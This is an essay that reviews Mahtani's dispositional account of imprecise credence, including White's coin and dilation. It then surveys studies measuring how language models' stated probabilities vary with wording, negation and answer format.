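For each scenario, the model collects every credence function that fits what you do there into a set. A credence function here is any assignment of numbers between 0 and 1 to all the claims you can consider. If the examiner tests you on HEADS alone and you name 0.5, the set for that scenario contains every function that gives HEADS 0.5. These functions differ on everything else, with some giving SARDINES 0.2 and others 0.9, because nothing you did in that scenario bears on sardines. Together, the sets for all the scenarios form the mega-set, which represents your credal state.

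Mahtani argues that her account is simpler than that of the imprecise probabilists, although it uses a set of sets where they use a single set of functions. Imprecise probabilists usually agree that your choices fix your credal state, which they represent with the set of functions. But no function in the set corresponds to any particular choice, so it is hard to say what a function that gives SARDINES 0.43 represents. Each set in Mahtani's mega-set represents your behaviour on one possible occasion. "Simpler" may be the wrong word for a model with an extra layer, but its relation to the facts it models is easier to state.

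### When an agent is rational

Mahtani explains the account with very small examples. Here are four scenarios, with the rates you would name in each.

| Scenario | Claims tested | Rates named | Does a probability function fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SARDINES | 0.4 | yes |
| 2 | SARDINES | 0.6 | yes |
| 3 | HEADS | 0.5 | yes |
| 4 | SARDINES and its negation | 0.4 and 0.5 | no |

On Mahtani's account, you are rational if every set in your mega-set contains at least one probability function. You would meet this requirement if only the first three scenarios were relevant. No probability function gives SARDINES both 0.4 and 0.6, but the requirement applies to each scenario separately. Adding the fourth scenario makes you irrational because your two rates there add up to 0.9 instead of 1, which leaves you open to a Dutch book.

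We can still talk as if you had one credence function, as long as we treat this as shorthand for facts about the mega-set. A description of your credences is true if every set in the mega-set contains at least one function that meets it, meaning that you act on every relevant occasion as if the description were true of you. In the first three scenarios, your credence in SARDINES is below 0.9, because this holds for every function in the sets for scenarios 1 and 2 and for some in the set for scenario 3. But it is false that your credence is below 0.5, because every function in the set for scenario 2 assigns SARDINES 0.6.

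Comparisons work the same way. Suppose you would name 0.4 for SARDINES and 0.3 for there being at least two tins in one scenario, and 0.6 and 0.5 in another. You are more confident of SARDINES than of there being at least two tins because you would name a higher number for SARDINES in each scenario, even though your 0.5 for two tins in the second is higher than your 0.4 for SARDINES in the first.

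A description of your credences has to match only one function in each set, so if no scenario tested you on snow, it would be true that your credence in snow is 0.2 and also true that it is 0.9. Mahtani discusses a related case, in which you name 0.4 for a claim P in one scenario and 0.3 for "P or Q" in another, and no scenario tests both. You would count as rational, and the description "0.4 in P and 0.3 in 'P or Q'" would be true of you, even though "P or Q" can't be less likely than P. She suggests assuming that every combination of claims you can consider comes up together in some relevant scenario. She thinks this assumption is optional because the descriptions are only shorthand, but the snow example suggests that the shorthand is of little use without it.

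### Functions that break the axioms

Mahtani expects the most resistance to her decision to allow functions that are not probability functions. Suppose P and Q cannot both be true, and a probability function gives P 0.4, Q 0.3 and "P or Q" 0.7. Another function gives the same numbers to P and Q but gives "P or Q" 0.8. This second function breaks the probability axioms, but it fits as well as the first in a scenario that tests only P and Q, so it goes into the set.

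Leaving such functions out would make the model less informative about irrational agents. No probability function fits scenario 4 or any other incoherent scenario, so the set for each would be empty. The model then couldn't distinguish someone who would name 0.4 for SARDINES and 0.5 for its negation from someone who would name 0.9 for both. Another reason to include these functions concerns rational agents and depends on a case discussed below.

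Mahtani notes a difficulty that Wlodek Rabinowicz has raised. De Finetti's test is usually said to reveal an agent's credence because any other answer has a negative expected value for the agent. But the theory of expected value assumes the probability axioms, so it can't explain the answers of someone whose credences break them. Mahtani sets the problem aside because she is not trying to justify the agent's choices, and she is willing to call the disputed functions "quasi-credence functions". That is fair if the mega-set only records what the agent would do, but it leaves a gap if the numbers are also supposed to explain the agent's choices.

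### Unstable choices and price gaps

Walley treats your credence as imprecise when there is a gap between your buying and selling prices for a bet, whereas Mahtani treats it as imprecise when you might either accept or refuse a bet on the same terms, with no reason for the difference.

The two signs, a gap between buying and selling prices and unstable choices, can occur separately. A dealer who always buys at 10 cents and sells at 80 has a wide gap but stable behaviour. Someone who names a single rate for both sides of a bet has no gap, but may name 0.3 on one occasion and 0.6 on another. De Finetti's test requires a single rate for both sides, so it can detect only the instability.

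This makes the dealer hard to classify. If he names the midpoint whenever an examiner forces him to give one rate, he will say 0.45 every time. The dispositional account then gives him a credence of exactly 0.45, the same as someone who has reliable statistics on neighbours and sardines. In her earlier paper on unstable betting, Mahtani could treat people with a fixed policy as exceptions, because she took instability to be only a symptom of imprecision. They are a bigger problem for the dispositional account, on which betting choices determine the credal state.

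### White's coin

The main advantage that Mahtani claims for her account concerns dilation, in which new evidence widens an agent's range of probabilities. Her example comes from the philosopher Roger White. You have no evidence at all about some claim P, and your credal set gives it every value strictly between 0 and 1. I know whether P is true. I paint over both sides of a fair coin, then write whichever of "P" and "not P" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. You know I have done this, but you can't tell which side is heads. I toss the coin and it lands with "P" showing. How confident should you now be that it landed heads?

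One function in your credal set gives P the value x. Before the toss, it gives HEADS 0.5 and treats the toss as independent of P, since whether P is true has no effect on how the coin falls.

| Possibility | Probability before the toss | Side showing |
|---|---|---|
| P true, coin lands heads | x/2 | "P" |
| P true, coin lands tails | x/2 | "not P" |
| P false, coin lands heads | (1 − x)/2 | "not P" |
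| P false, coin lands tails | (1 − x)/2 | "P" |

Seeing "P" rules out the two middle rows. The remaining two had a total probability of x/2 + (1 − x)/2, which is 1/2 whatever x is. Conditioning divides each row's probability by 1/2, so the first row now has probability x and the last has 1 − x. Of these two rows, HEADS and P are both true only in the first, so the probability of HEADS has gone from 0.5 to x, while that of P is still x.

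Each function now gives HEADS the value x that it gave P, so one that gave P 0.2 now gives HEADS 0.2. Since the functions in your set give P every value strictly between 0 and 1, they now give HEADS every such value too. If the coin had landed with "not P" showing, each function would have given HEADS 1 − x, and the range would have been just as wide. You can therefore predict before the toss that your credence in HEADS will go from exactly 0.5 to almost completely indeterminate, whichever side comes up.

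Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because you watched a fair coin fall and learned nothing that seems to favour heads or tails. Joyce defends the result by arguing that the side showing does bear on HEADS. If you thought P likely, seeing "P" would be a sign that the coin had landed heads, and if you thought P unlikely, it would be a sign of tails. Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, accepts both conditionals but points out that you have no evidence that P is likely or unlikely. He objects that Joyce shows how the model produces its answer without showing that the answer is right. This objection has force, but it would not persuade someone with independent reasons to accept the model.

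### How the dispositional account avoids the spread

Joyce also wrote that dilation is "entirely unavoidable on any view that allows imprecise probabilities". Mahtani argues that this claim is false, but she takes no position on whether dilation is a fault.

Once you have seen "P", you are certain of MATCH, the claim that P and HEADS are either both true or both false. It seems to follow that you must have the same credence in P as in HEADS. With a credal set it does follow, because any probability function that gives MATCH 1 must give P and HEADS the same value. So if your credence in HEADS stays at exactly 0.5, your credence in P must become exactly 0.5, and if your credence in P keeps its range, your credence in HEADS must take on that range.

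The dispositional account requires the rates you name to fit a single probability function only within each scenario. Suppose that after the toss you would name 0.5 for HEADS whenever the examiner tests you on it, and 1 for MATCH whenever the test includes it. If the test includes P along with HEADS or MATCH, you would name 0.5 for P. If it covers P alone, you would answer on a whim, and for every number strictly between 0 and 1 there is some scenario in which you would name it.

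Each of these scenarios has a probability function that fits it, so you are rational. Your credence in HEADS is 0.5, because every set in the mega-set contains a function that gives HEADS that value. Your credence in MATCH is 1 for the same reason. We can say only that your credence in P lies between 0 and 1, as it did before the toss. It is not 0.5, because in one scenario you name 0.35 for P alone, and every function that fits that scenario gives P 0.35.

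Mahtani thinks a sensible person would behave this way. The toss gives you no reason to change your bets on HEADS, and it doesn't seem to tell you anything useful about P. But when you are betting on both, your bets on P have to match your bets on HEADS. If you named 0.35 for P and 0.5 for HEADS at the same time, the examiner could make you sell a $1 ticket on P for 35 cents and buy one on HEADS for 50. The tickets pay out in exactly the same cases, so you would be sure to lose 15 cents.

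The example also gives the other reason for allowing functions that break the axioms. A probability function that gives P 0.3 and HEADS 0.5 can give MATCH at most 0.8, which is 0.3 for both being true plus 0.5 for both being false. So if the model allowed only probability functions, no function in the set for the scenario where you name 0.3 for P alone would give HEADS 0.5 and MATCH 1. The model would no longer represent you as holding both credences together, although you bet in line with them whenever the examiner asks.

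An imprecise probabilist would have trouble describing the same person. On the common rule that each choice must be best according to some function in the set (E-admissibility), the set has to contain functions for all the rates you might name for P. Each of them gives MATCH 1, so each gives HEADS the same value as P. The model will therefore represent your credence in HEADS as the whole range between 0 and 1, although you would never name anything but 0.5. This is a good argument that the mega-set contains more information about how people behave, but it leaves open whether the behaviour is reasonable.

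### Does the toss say anything about P?

Smith agrees that HEADS should stay at 0.5 but thinks that P should become 0.5 as well. White had claimed that seeing "P" should not affect your credence in P, and Mahtani's example relies on a similar judgement. Smith replies that the coin is a roundabout form of testimony. Suppose I write the true claim on one face of a 100-sided die and the false claim on the other 99, and you see "P" come up. The claim you see has a 1 per cent chance of being the true one, so your credence in P should be 0.01. The same reasoning gives 0.5 for White's coin, which is equivalent to a two-sided die.

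Smith reaches this result with a different theory, based on belief functions. These can give low values to both a claim and its negation when there is little evidence for either, so the two values need not add up to 1. Smith does not discuss Mahtani's account, but his die example poses a problem for it. Suppose you see "P" come up on the die and the examiner then tests you on P alone. You can name 0.9 and still meet Mahtani's requirement, because some probability function gives P 0.9 and you have made no other bets in that scenario. Yet 99 of the 100 faces carry the false claim. Mahtani does not say that anyone should answer this way, but her requirement allows it.

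The requirement also doesn't commit you to keeping HEADS at 0.5. Someone who named 0.35 for both P and HEADS after the toss, and 0.7 for both on another occasion, would be just as rational by Mahtani's standard. Her account makes dilation optional, which is enough to answer Joyce. To call dilation irrational, she would need a further principle about how credences should respond to evidence.

### When something has to change

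In some cases the account does require a change. Suppose that before the toss you had some evidence about P, and your credence in it ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. In each function in a credal set, the value for HEADS would move to the value for P, so your credence in HEADS would go from 0.5 to the range from 0.6 to 0.8. This change seems right, because you thought P more likely true than false, and if P is true, the side marked "P" is heads.

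The dispositional account also requires a change once you are certain of MATCH. In a scenario that tests P, HEADS and MATCH together, you must name 1 for MATCH and therefore the same number for P and HEADS. You can't do this if you would only ever name 0.5 for HEADS and only numbers between 0.6 and 0.8 for P. Mahtani concludes that, in general, once you are certain of MATCH your ranges for P and HEADS must overlap. This demand is much weaker than that of conditioning. You could meet it by leaving HEADS at 0.5 and stretching your range for P down to 0.5, even though the evidence should change your range for HEADS and not your range for P.

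Mahtani leaves how credences should change over time to another paper. The usual rule for credal sets, conditioning every function in the set, doesn't transfer easily to the dispositional account. Suppose you would name 0.4 for SARDINES in some scenario, and you then learn that your neighbour is vegan. The set for that scenario contains every function that gives SARDINES 0.4, including functions on which vegans nearly always keep sardines, so conditioning it would leave almost every value for SARDINES open. The mega-set could show how you take the two claims to be related only if the scenarios included bets that are called off if your neighbour is not vegan.

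The definition of a scenario is also an obstacle. Choices belong to the same scenario only if the agent has the same relevant evidence throughout, so learning something relevant always begins a new scenario. A requirement that applies only within scenarios can't connect what an agent would bet before learning something relevant with what they would bet afterwards. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, discusses a different kind of change, in which an agent comes to consider claims that had not occurred to them. She argues that a model of this change must include the agent's dispositional attitudes towards those claims before the agent is aware of them.

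### A decision rule that follows the agent

On the dispositional account, an agent should act in a way that fits every function in at least one set in their mega-set. But the mega-set only records what the agent would choose, so if you are deciding whether to pay 35 cents for a ticket on SARDINES, the rule permits whatever you might do anyway.

Mahtani admits the circularity and says that imprecise probabilism shares it. If your choices determine which functions are in your credal set, and the set determines which choices are permissible, the reasoning is circular in the same way, with an extra step. She says the normative part of her account is the requirement of coherence within each scenario. This requirement rules out some choices, including refusing both of Elga's bets when they are offered in quick succession.

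Mahtani's comparison is fair to imprecise probabilists who define credal states by choices and add nothing more. Levi and Joyce also have a view about what the credal set should contain, given the evidence. They can tell someone who would name 0.95 for SARDINES that nothing they know supports so high a figure. Mahtani can't say this without adding to her account. In a note she mentions one possible addition, the principal principle, which is roughly the rule that your credence in an outcome should equal its chance if you know the chance. Without it, you could name 0.2 for a fair coin landing heads in one scenario and 0.9 in another, and still count as rational. The principle would rule this out, but it wouldn't help with SARDINES, which has no known chance.

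### Where one scenario ends

Conflict matters only within a scenario, so it matters where one scenario ends and the next begins. The agent must have the same evidence, preferences and powers of rationality throughout a scenario, but this isn't enough to make it a single scenario. If you bet on SARDINES and then learn that the bet is off, you may choose differently when the examiner offers a similar one, because, as Mahtani puts it, "the slate has been wiped clean". Choices clearly belong to the same scenario if they come in quick succession, the agent knows in advance which choices are coming and in what order, and the outcomes matter to the agent and add up. Between these cases, she thinks the term "scenario" is vague and our judgements about what rationality permits should guide us.

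Suppose you sell a $1 ticket on SARDINES for 40 cents in the morning, and after lunch a different bookmaker unexpectedly asks you to sell one on its negation, which you do for 50 cents. Both bets are settled on Friday, and you are certain to lose 10 cents overall. Mahtani's criteria don't settle whether you were irrational. The outcomes add up, which suggests that both sales belong to one scenario, but the sales were hours apart and you didn't know the second offer was coming. Mahtani uses judgements about rationality to draw the boundary between scenarios, so the boundary can't settle a dispute about whether you were rational. She says she does not mean to reduce rationality to anything else, which answers the charge of circularity but leaves the hard cases unresolved. She is right, though, that imprecise probabilists need a similar notion to explain which strings of choices must fit together.

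Naming different numbers in different scenarios is easiest to defend when only one of the scenarios can happen. You might have named 0.4 or 0.6, but you take the test only once, so nobody can exploit the difference. If you name 0.6 today and 0.4 tomorrow, and both bets stand, an examiner can make you buy first and sell second, so that you are certain to lose 20 cents. Mahtani can call this irrational only by counting the two days as one scenario.

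The same tolerance handles Ellsberg's urn sensibly, if we extend the account from De Finetti's test to choices between tickets. Someone who would pay a cent to bet on red instead of blue, and on another occasion a cent to bet on "blue or yellow" instead of "red or yellow", makes a coherent choice each time. If they pay both cents in a single scenario, no probability function fits. This seems right, because they have paid two cents without changing what they will win. Tickets on red and on "blue or yellow" together pay exactly one prize whatever colour is drawn, and so do tickets on blue and on "red or yellow".

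### Eriksson and Hájek's objections

Not everyone's bets reveal what they believe. Mahtani cites Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek's "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007) for a group of objections to defining credences by actual or hypothetical bets. If someone with a moral objection to betting named rates at random, the dispositional account would get their credences badly wrong. They could be certain that the coin is fair, but their answers on HEADS would be scattered from 0 to 1, like those of someone who knew nothing about the coin.

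Mahtani replies by including choices that don't involve betting. How confident you are that your train is about to leave shows in whether you walk or run to the platform, as well as in how you would bet on it. She draws on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its role in a network of causes and effects, including what a person perceives and how they behave. Bets are then one kind of behaviour among many, and the bets of someone who objects to gambling need not count for much. However, she formalizes a simpler view, on which only De Finetti's test counts, and leaves the extension to other choices for later.

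The reply is plausible, but it loses some of the precision that made the simpler account attractive. Suppose that missing the train would cost you $30, and you would pay $3 to avoid having to run. If you run, this shows only that you think there is at least a 10 per cent chance that running will make the difference. Your choice fits every credence function that puts that chance at 0.1 or above, whereas a De Finetti test would fit only those that give it one exact value. We can also infer this much only if we already know how much you mind running and missing trains. Functionalists accept that defining one mental state may require mentioning all the others, but if the account does so, we can no longer tell which functions fit a scenario from the choices made there alone.

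### Is "credence" a vague word?

Mahtani also explores a different response to the same problem in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, where she compares a credence to a resting heart rate. Your resting heart rate is the rate at which your heart would beat if you were at rest, but that rate would differ slightly depending on whether you were lying down in a cool room or sitting up in a warm one. The argument that threatened your credence in SARDINES would therefore imply that you have no resting heart rate, yet your doctor asks for it and uses the answer, and it is certainly between 20 and 200 beats a minute. Mahtani proposes that you do have a resting heart rate, but that it is vague what that rate is. She says the same of your credence.

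She applies supervaluationism, a standard theory of vagueness. A vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and a sentence is definitely true if it is true on all of them. On each precise reading of "credence", you have exactly one credence in SARDINES, perhaps 0.352 on one reading and 0.353 on another. The orthodox Bayesian claim that you have a precise credence is therefore definitely true, even though "credence" is vague and no particular number is definitely your credence.

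One attraction of this view is that each precise reading covers everyone at all times, so we can say that your credence is higher than mine, or higher than it was yesterday. Imprecise probabilists have to add a rule for comparing two credal sets. The view also avoids exact boundaries. A range from 0.1 to 0.8 has precise ends, and explaining why the lower end is 0.1 instead of 0.101 is no easier than choosing between 0.356 and 0.357. Mahtani can say that the phrase "acceptable way of being made precise" is itself vague. The dispositional account faces a version of this problem too, since it is vague which situations are closest and which choices make up one scenario, whereas the mega-set either contains a given set or does not.

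In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) starts from the same complaint about exact boundaries. He writes that our credences are more like clouds than marbles, and clouds have neither precise edges nor precise positions. He keeps credal sets but treats them as imperfect models of something vaguer. He also thinks single functions and credal sets represent different aspects of a vague credence, and he combines them in one model. Mahtani replies that we don't need a new model, because existing theories of vagueness already explain what we find odd about exact credences.

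Mahtani's vagueness view makes choosing harder. If a ticket on SARDINES costs 35 cents, buying it maximises expected value on some precise readings of "credence" and refusing it does on others, so neither choice is definitely rational. She suggests that the view could borrow a rule such as E-admissibility or maximin and apply it to precise readings instead of credence functions, but this would remove some of the view's advantage in simplicity.

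The view also loses the dispositional account's advantage on White's coin. On each precise reading, a rational agent has one probability function and updates it by conditioning. If your credence in P is x on some reading, your credence in HEADS on that reading becomes x when you see "P". Before the toss, it was definitely true that your credence in HEADS was 0.5, but afterward this is true only on the readings that put your credence in P at 0.5.

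## How much do language models' stated probabilities change with the wording?

To find out how much of the gap between Gemini's two answers about India and Pakistan was due to chance, a researcher would have to give the model each wording many times, in a fresh context each time. They could then compare the spread of answers to a single wording with the gap between the wordings' averages.

### Separating chance from wording

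Answers to the identical prompt differ through sampling variation. Wording variation is the difference between the average answers to prompts that ask the same question in different words. Statisticians often measure spread by variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because it splits exactly into these two parts:

total variance = average variance within wordings + variance of the wording averages

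Suppose a model answers three wordings of a question equally often. Its stated probabilities average 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, and the answers to each wording have a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance within each wording is 0.05², or 0.0025. The averages lie 0.10, 0 and 0.10 from the overall mean of 0.60, so their variance is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.0067. The total variance is about 0.0092, and about 73 per cent of it comes from the wording. Repeating only one wording would not reveal that part of the variance.

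The percentage of variance that comes from wording can be high even when wording has little effect. If a model always answered 0.59 to one wording, 0.60 to another and 0.61 to a third, all of its variance would come from wording, but few decisions would depend on the difference. Lowering the temperature tends to raise the percentage because it reduces sampling variation.

The share of variance attributed to wording is too high if the researcher collects only a few answers per wording, because averages of small samples differ by chance even when the wording has no effect. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *Mapping from Meaning*, where they applied the same split to trivia answers from Llama 2, an older Meta model. They converted the answers into vectors so that variance would measure differences in meaning. With two paraphrases and six answers to each, wording accounted for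 38 per cent of the variance in the chat version of the model, against about 17 per cent expected if wording made no difference. With six paraphrases and two answers to each, it accounted for about 54 per cent, against 50 per cent expected by chance.

The share of variance due to the prompt also depends on the kind of output measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36 per cent of the variance in the originality of models' ideas to the prompt and 11 per cent to sampling. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounts for 4 per cent and sampling for 34.

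### Repeating the identical prompt

Sampling variation can be very small. When Andrews and Sarkar sampled GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts repeatedly, nearly all of them were identical, so averaging them removed little of their incoherence.

The task may explain this stability. Each prompt listed a stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range. In one example, the stated probabilities were 0.4000 (24/60) for a small fall, 0.3833 (23/60) for a small rise and 0.8167 (49/60) for either. The model seems to have counted the days in each range and made a mistake, since 24 and 23 make 47, not 49. Consistent with this, incoherence fell when Andrews and Sarkar put the correct counts in the prompt, and rose when they told the model to do the counting itself.

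A model that answers by counting the items in a list will usually get the same number each time. A question about war between India and Pakistan has no such list, so answers to it might vary more. Andrews and Sarkar also repeated the questions with only one of their 15 models.

Repeating a question within one conversation is a different test, because the earlier answers remain in the context. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which models repeatedly answered the same multiple-choice question. Their probabilities for the options drifted in the early rounds, although a model's own answers give it no new evidence about the question and so should not shift its probabilities systematically.

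### Paraphrases

The India and Pakistan question comes from a small test. Filbry and colleagues took questions about future events from ForecastBench, a public collection, and built ten scenarios for each of three rules. The rules were that equivalent descriptions should get the same probability, that probabilities should add up to 1, and that a narrower event should not be more likely than a broader one that includes it. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's newer open model Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 32B.

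The high rates of incoherence found across separate conversations are only rough estimates. With ten scenarios per rule, an observed rate of 50 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 24 to 76 per cent. The rates also don't show how large the gaps were, or how many would have appeared if the wording had stayed the same.

The size of a gap depends on the scale used to measure it. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a trader who profits by correcting a forecaster's inconsistent probabilities, with payments set by a logarithmic scoring rule. If the forecaster gives p to one wording and q to another, the trader's guaranteed profit is −2 log(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))). By this measure, the gap between 3 and 10 per cent is more than four times as serious as the gap between 50 and 57, whereas the variance calculation above treats them as equal because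 both are seven points wide. The logarithmic measure seems right for rare disasters, where going from 3 to 10 per cent more than triples the expected loss.

Paraphrases also change models' answers to ordinary questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that answers to paraphrased questions were mismatched at a rate of 12.7 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 3.1 per cent for GPT-4.1. These rates don't measure changes in stated probability, since a model's answer can stay the same while its stated confidence changes, or vice versa.

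### Changing the form of the answer

The instructions for answering are also part of the prompt. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) compared asking for a single number with asking for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely the model thought it was. The weighted average served as the answer. The main experiment covered GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings, GPT-OSS-120B and the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

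In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol was given a description of Tomasz, a keen hiker who keeps a list of the birds he sees. The model gave a 2 per cent probability that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. When it gave five estimates, they ranged from 0.5 to 5 per cent and averaged 1.925 per cent.

The two formats did not always give such similar results. Jhang specified 45 statistical tests in advance, some comparing the formats and others looking for familiar biases. Eleven confirmed an effect in some direction, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set for an effect to matter (five percentage points for most of the probability tests). In that test, Jhang told the model that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should have been 100 per cent. With five estimates instead of one, GPT-OSS-120B was about 11 points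 further from 100 per cent, while Sonnet 5.5 was about 4 points closer.

A later experiment separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. Asking for weights changed the estimates themselves, raising the average error by 2.75 points on problems with a known answer. Using the weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

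The scale also affected the answers. On scales shorter than the usual 0 to 100, models repeated percentages from the question less often, but their errors grew. Jhang cautions that the drop in repetition may not mean less copying, since a percentage from the question is harder to reproduce on another scale.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Asking Is Not Enough*, compared models' stated probabilities with their token probabilities. They kept the prompt template, scale and output format for stated confidence fixed and varied other parts of the comparison, such as which answer string they scored. They argue that results depend on such choices, which researchers rarely make explicit.

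### Negation

One can also estimate a model's credence in a claim by asking for the probability of the claim's negation and subtracting the answer from 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* therefore treats negation as a kind of paraphrase and uses the same formula for both. When asked directly, Gemini gave a 50 per cent chance that a Democrat would win in 2028, but it gave a 55 per cent chance that the winner would not be a Democrat, which implies 45 per cent for a Democrat.

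Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent when a single query asked about both an event and its negation. Pairing less closely related events made the model less coherent, so the improvement did not come simply from asking two questions at once.

Jhang tested a related change of frame, using problems about two groups that made up 60 and 40 per cent of a population. Each problem gave either the groups' success rates or their failure rates. With success rates of 35 and 55 per cent, for example, the overall chance of success is 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 55, or 43 per cent. It is still 43 per cent if the problem gives failure rates of 65 and 45 per cent instead. Both versions have the same correct answer, so any difference between a model's estimates is an error. Asking for weighted estimates widened the difference by about 3.9 points.

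### Related questions asked separately

For any two events A and B, the probability of A plus the probability of B equals the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A or B". In 2024 Zhu and Griffiths found that language models' probability judgments broke identities like this one. According to Jhang's literature review, the incoherence was smaller in larger models. The review also cites a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5's judgments broke probability rules 18.8 per cent of the time, compared with 58.5 per cent for people's judgments.

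Newer models can still be badly incoherent when they answer related questions separately. Kotawala (2026) gives an example with four outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. The model's probabilities were 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, so someone betting at those rates would pay $2.50 for tickets that together return $1. Kotawala tried three remedies, including a prompt that accounted for how the outcomes were related, and each failed or made things worse.

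Andrews and Sarkar's tests give a better idea of how much models differ. They asked 15 models 14 related questions about the next day's return for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. They measured incoherence as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. They show that this also equals the smallest margin within which all the answers could be adjusted to become coherent. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.002, so its answers typically needed to change by no more than about 0.2 percentage points. For Mistral Small 3.2, the figure was 20 percentage points. Adding questions that linked two stocks or several days increased incoherence.

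Jhang gave models character sketches like that of Tomasz, each with a likely event A and an unlikely event B, and asked for the probabilities of B and of "A and B" either in separate calls or together. "A and B" can't be more probable than B alone, but people sometimes judge it more probable because A makes the story sound right. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the probability of "A and B" minus that of B was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher in separate calls. Even in separate calls, Sonnet 5.5 and one setting of Gemini gave "A and B" a lower probability than B on average, so the increase doesn't mean that the models usually made the human mistake.

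*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (2026) compares models' estimates for a whole population with the totals implied by their estimates for its subgroups. The two often disagreed, and the implied totals were more accurate. The models seem to have had relevant knowledge that they didn't use when asked about the whole population.

Checking calibration would not reveal these problems. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that widely used confidence measures systematically violated coherence rules even when they appeared well calibrated.

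### Conditional questions and new evidence

Conditional questions, about how likely one thing is if another is true, provide a further test, because a model's answers about a claim and some evidence determine the probability it should give the claim after seeing the evidence. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.3, and gives a piece of evidence a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. By conditioning, its probability for the claim after seeing the evidence should be 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63.

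In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how closely models' updates followed Bayes' rule. Some ways of taking in the evidence gave nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the models seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often led to better performance on later tasks than exact Bayesian calculation did.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' credences about the world were wrong. An error in the inputs carries through to the answer even when the calculation is exact. If the model in the example should have given 0.5 instead of 0.8, the correct answer was about 0.52. A model that answered 0.5 despite its own figures would have been incoherent but more accurate.

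The order of the questions also matters. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and another model combined evidence almost as well as Bayes' rule requires in a scenario about doctors, nurses and gender. But the probabilities they reported afterwards depended substantially on the order in which researchers asked for them, more than people's did.

### Four reasons for an answer to change

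A gap between two answers doesn't explain itself. At least four causes could produce one, and the variance calculation can't distinguish them.

The model's choice of number may be arbitrary because several numbers fit the evidence about equally well, as when a person chooses between 0.356 and 0.357 for the sardines. If so, a wording that raises the answer to one question should be as likely to lower the answer to the next. Rounding to multiples of five, a human habit that Ulmer and colleagues describe, can make these changes larger, so a change from 45 to 50 per cent may mean very little.

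Repeating a prompt reveals that an answer is arbitrary only if the answer varies between runs. An arbitrary answer may also be the same every time the wording is the same, so GPT-OSS-120B's identical answers could still be arbitrary.

Irrelevant wording may push a model's answers in a predictable direction. To show this kind of bias, a researcher should predict the direction in advance and test it on many questions, preferably ones with known answers. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to their prompts, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way". Six of the seven notes made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent. A user's uninformed guess of 70 per cent and a remark about feeling optimistic had the largest effects, and some notes increased incoherence about tenfold. These results suggest bias but don't establish it, because a note can make answers contradict each other without pushing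 them all the same way.

Jhang did measure direction, but for estimates of quantities rather than probabilities. Before asking for an estimate, Jhang showed the model a high or low number and said it came from a random-number generator. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to the random numbers, Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95 and GPT-OSS-120B about 0.04. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 also scored low. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) found that models were more suggestible on claims where they were less accurate, so bias may be greater on topics a model knows less about.

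The wording of a question can carry information. Someone who asks whether a death toll will "reach four figures" may have heard something alarming, so a model could reasonably raise its estimate a little. If this explains the change, the change should disappear when the researcher tells the model that a coin toss decided the wording. Jhang ran a similar test with everyday decisions, asking how likely one option was to be the better one for the person concerned. In some prompts, a random process had made an option the status quo or the default. In others, an independent adviser who had studied the person's circumstances recommended it. The advice moved the average answer by more than five points in every configuration, while none of the planned tests confirmed an effect of the random labels. A model that responds to information should behave this way, although the tests can't rule out a small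 effect of the labels.

Andrews and Sarkar added a news headline about a company to their questions about its stock. The headline could justify different probabilities from those the model gave without it, but not contradictions among the answers, since all 14 questions about that stock came with the same headline. The answers contradicted each other more than they did without it.

A model may not recognise that two wordings of a question are equivalent. To test this, a researcher can show it both and ask whether they must have the same answer. If it answers no, it has misunderstood at least one of them. If it answers yes but still gives different probabilities in fresh contexts, it can recognise the equivalence but doesn't apply it when it is given only one wording.

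The evidence favours the second diagnosis for recent models. When Filbry and colleagues put the related questions in one conversation, Gemma 4 broke the rules of probability in only one of 30 scenarios. When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in one query, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting common representation to keep their answers consistent across separate conversations.

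In a single conversation, a model can give matching answers to paraphrased questions by repeating its earlier number. Repetition doesn't explain how the models made the probabilities of different outcomes add up to 1. Another check would be to follow the question about 1,000 deaths with one about 10,000, which looks similar but should get a lower probability.

### Do stronger models vary less?

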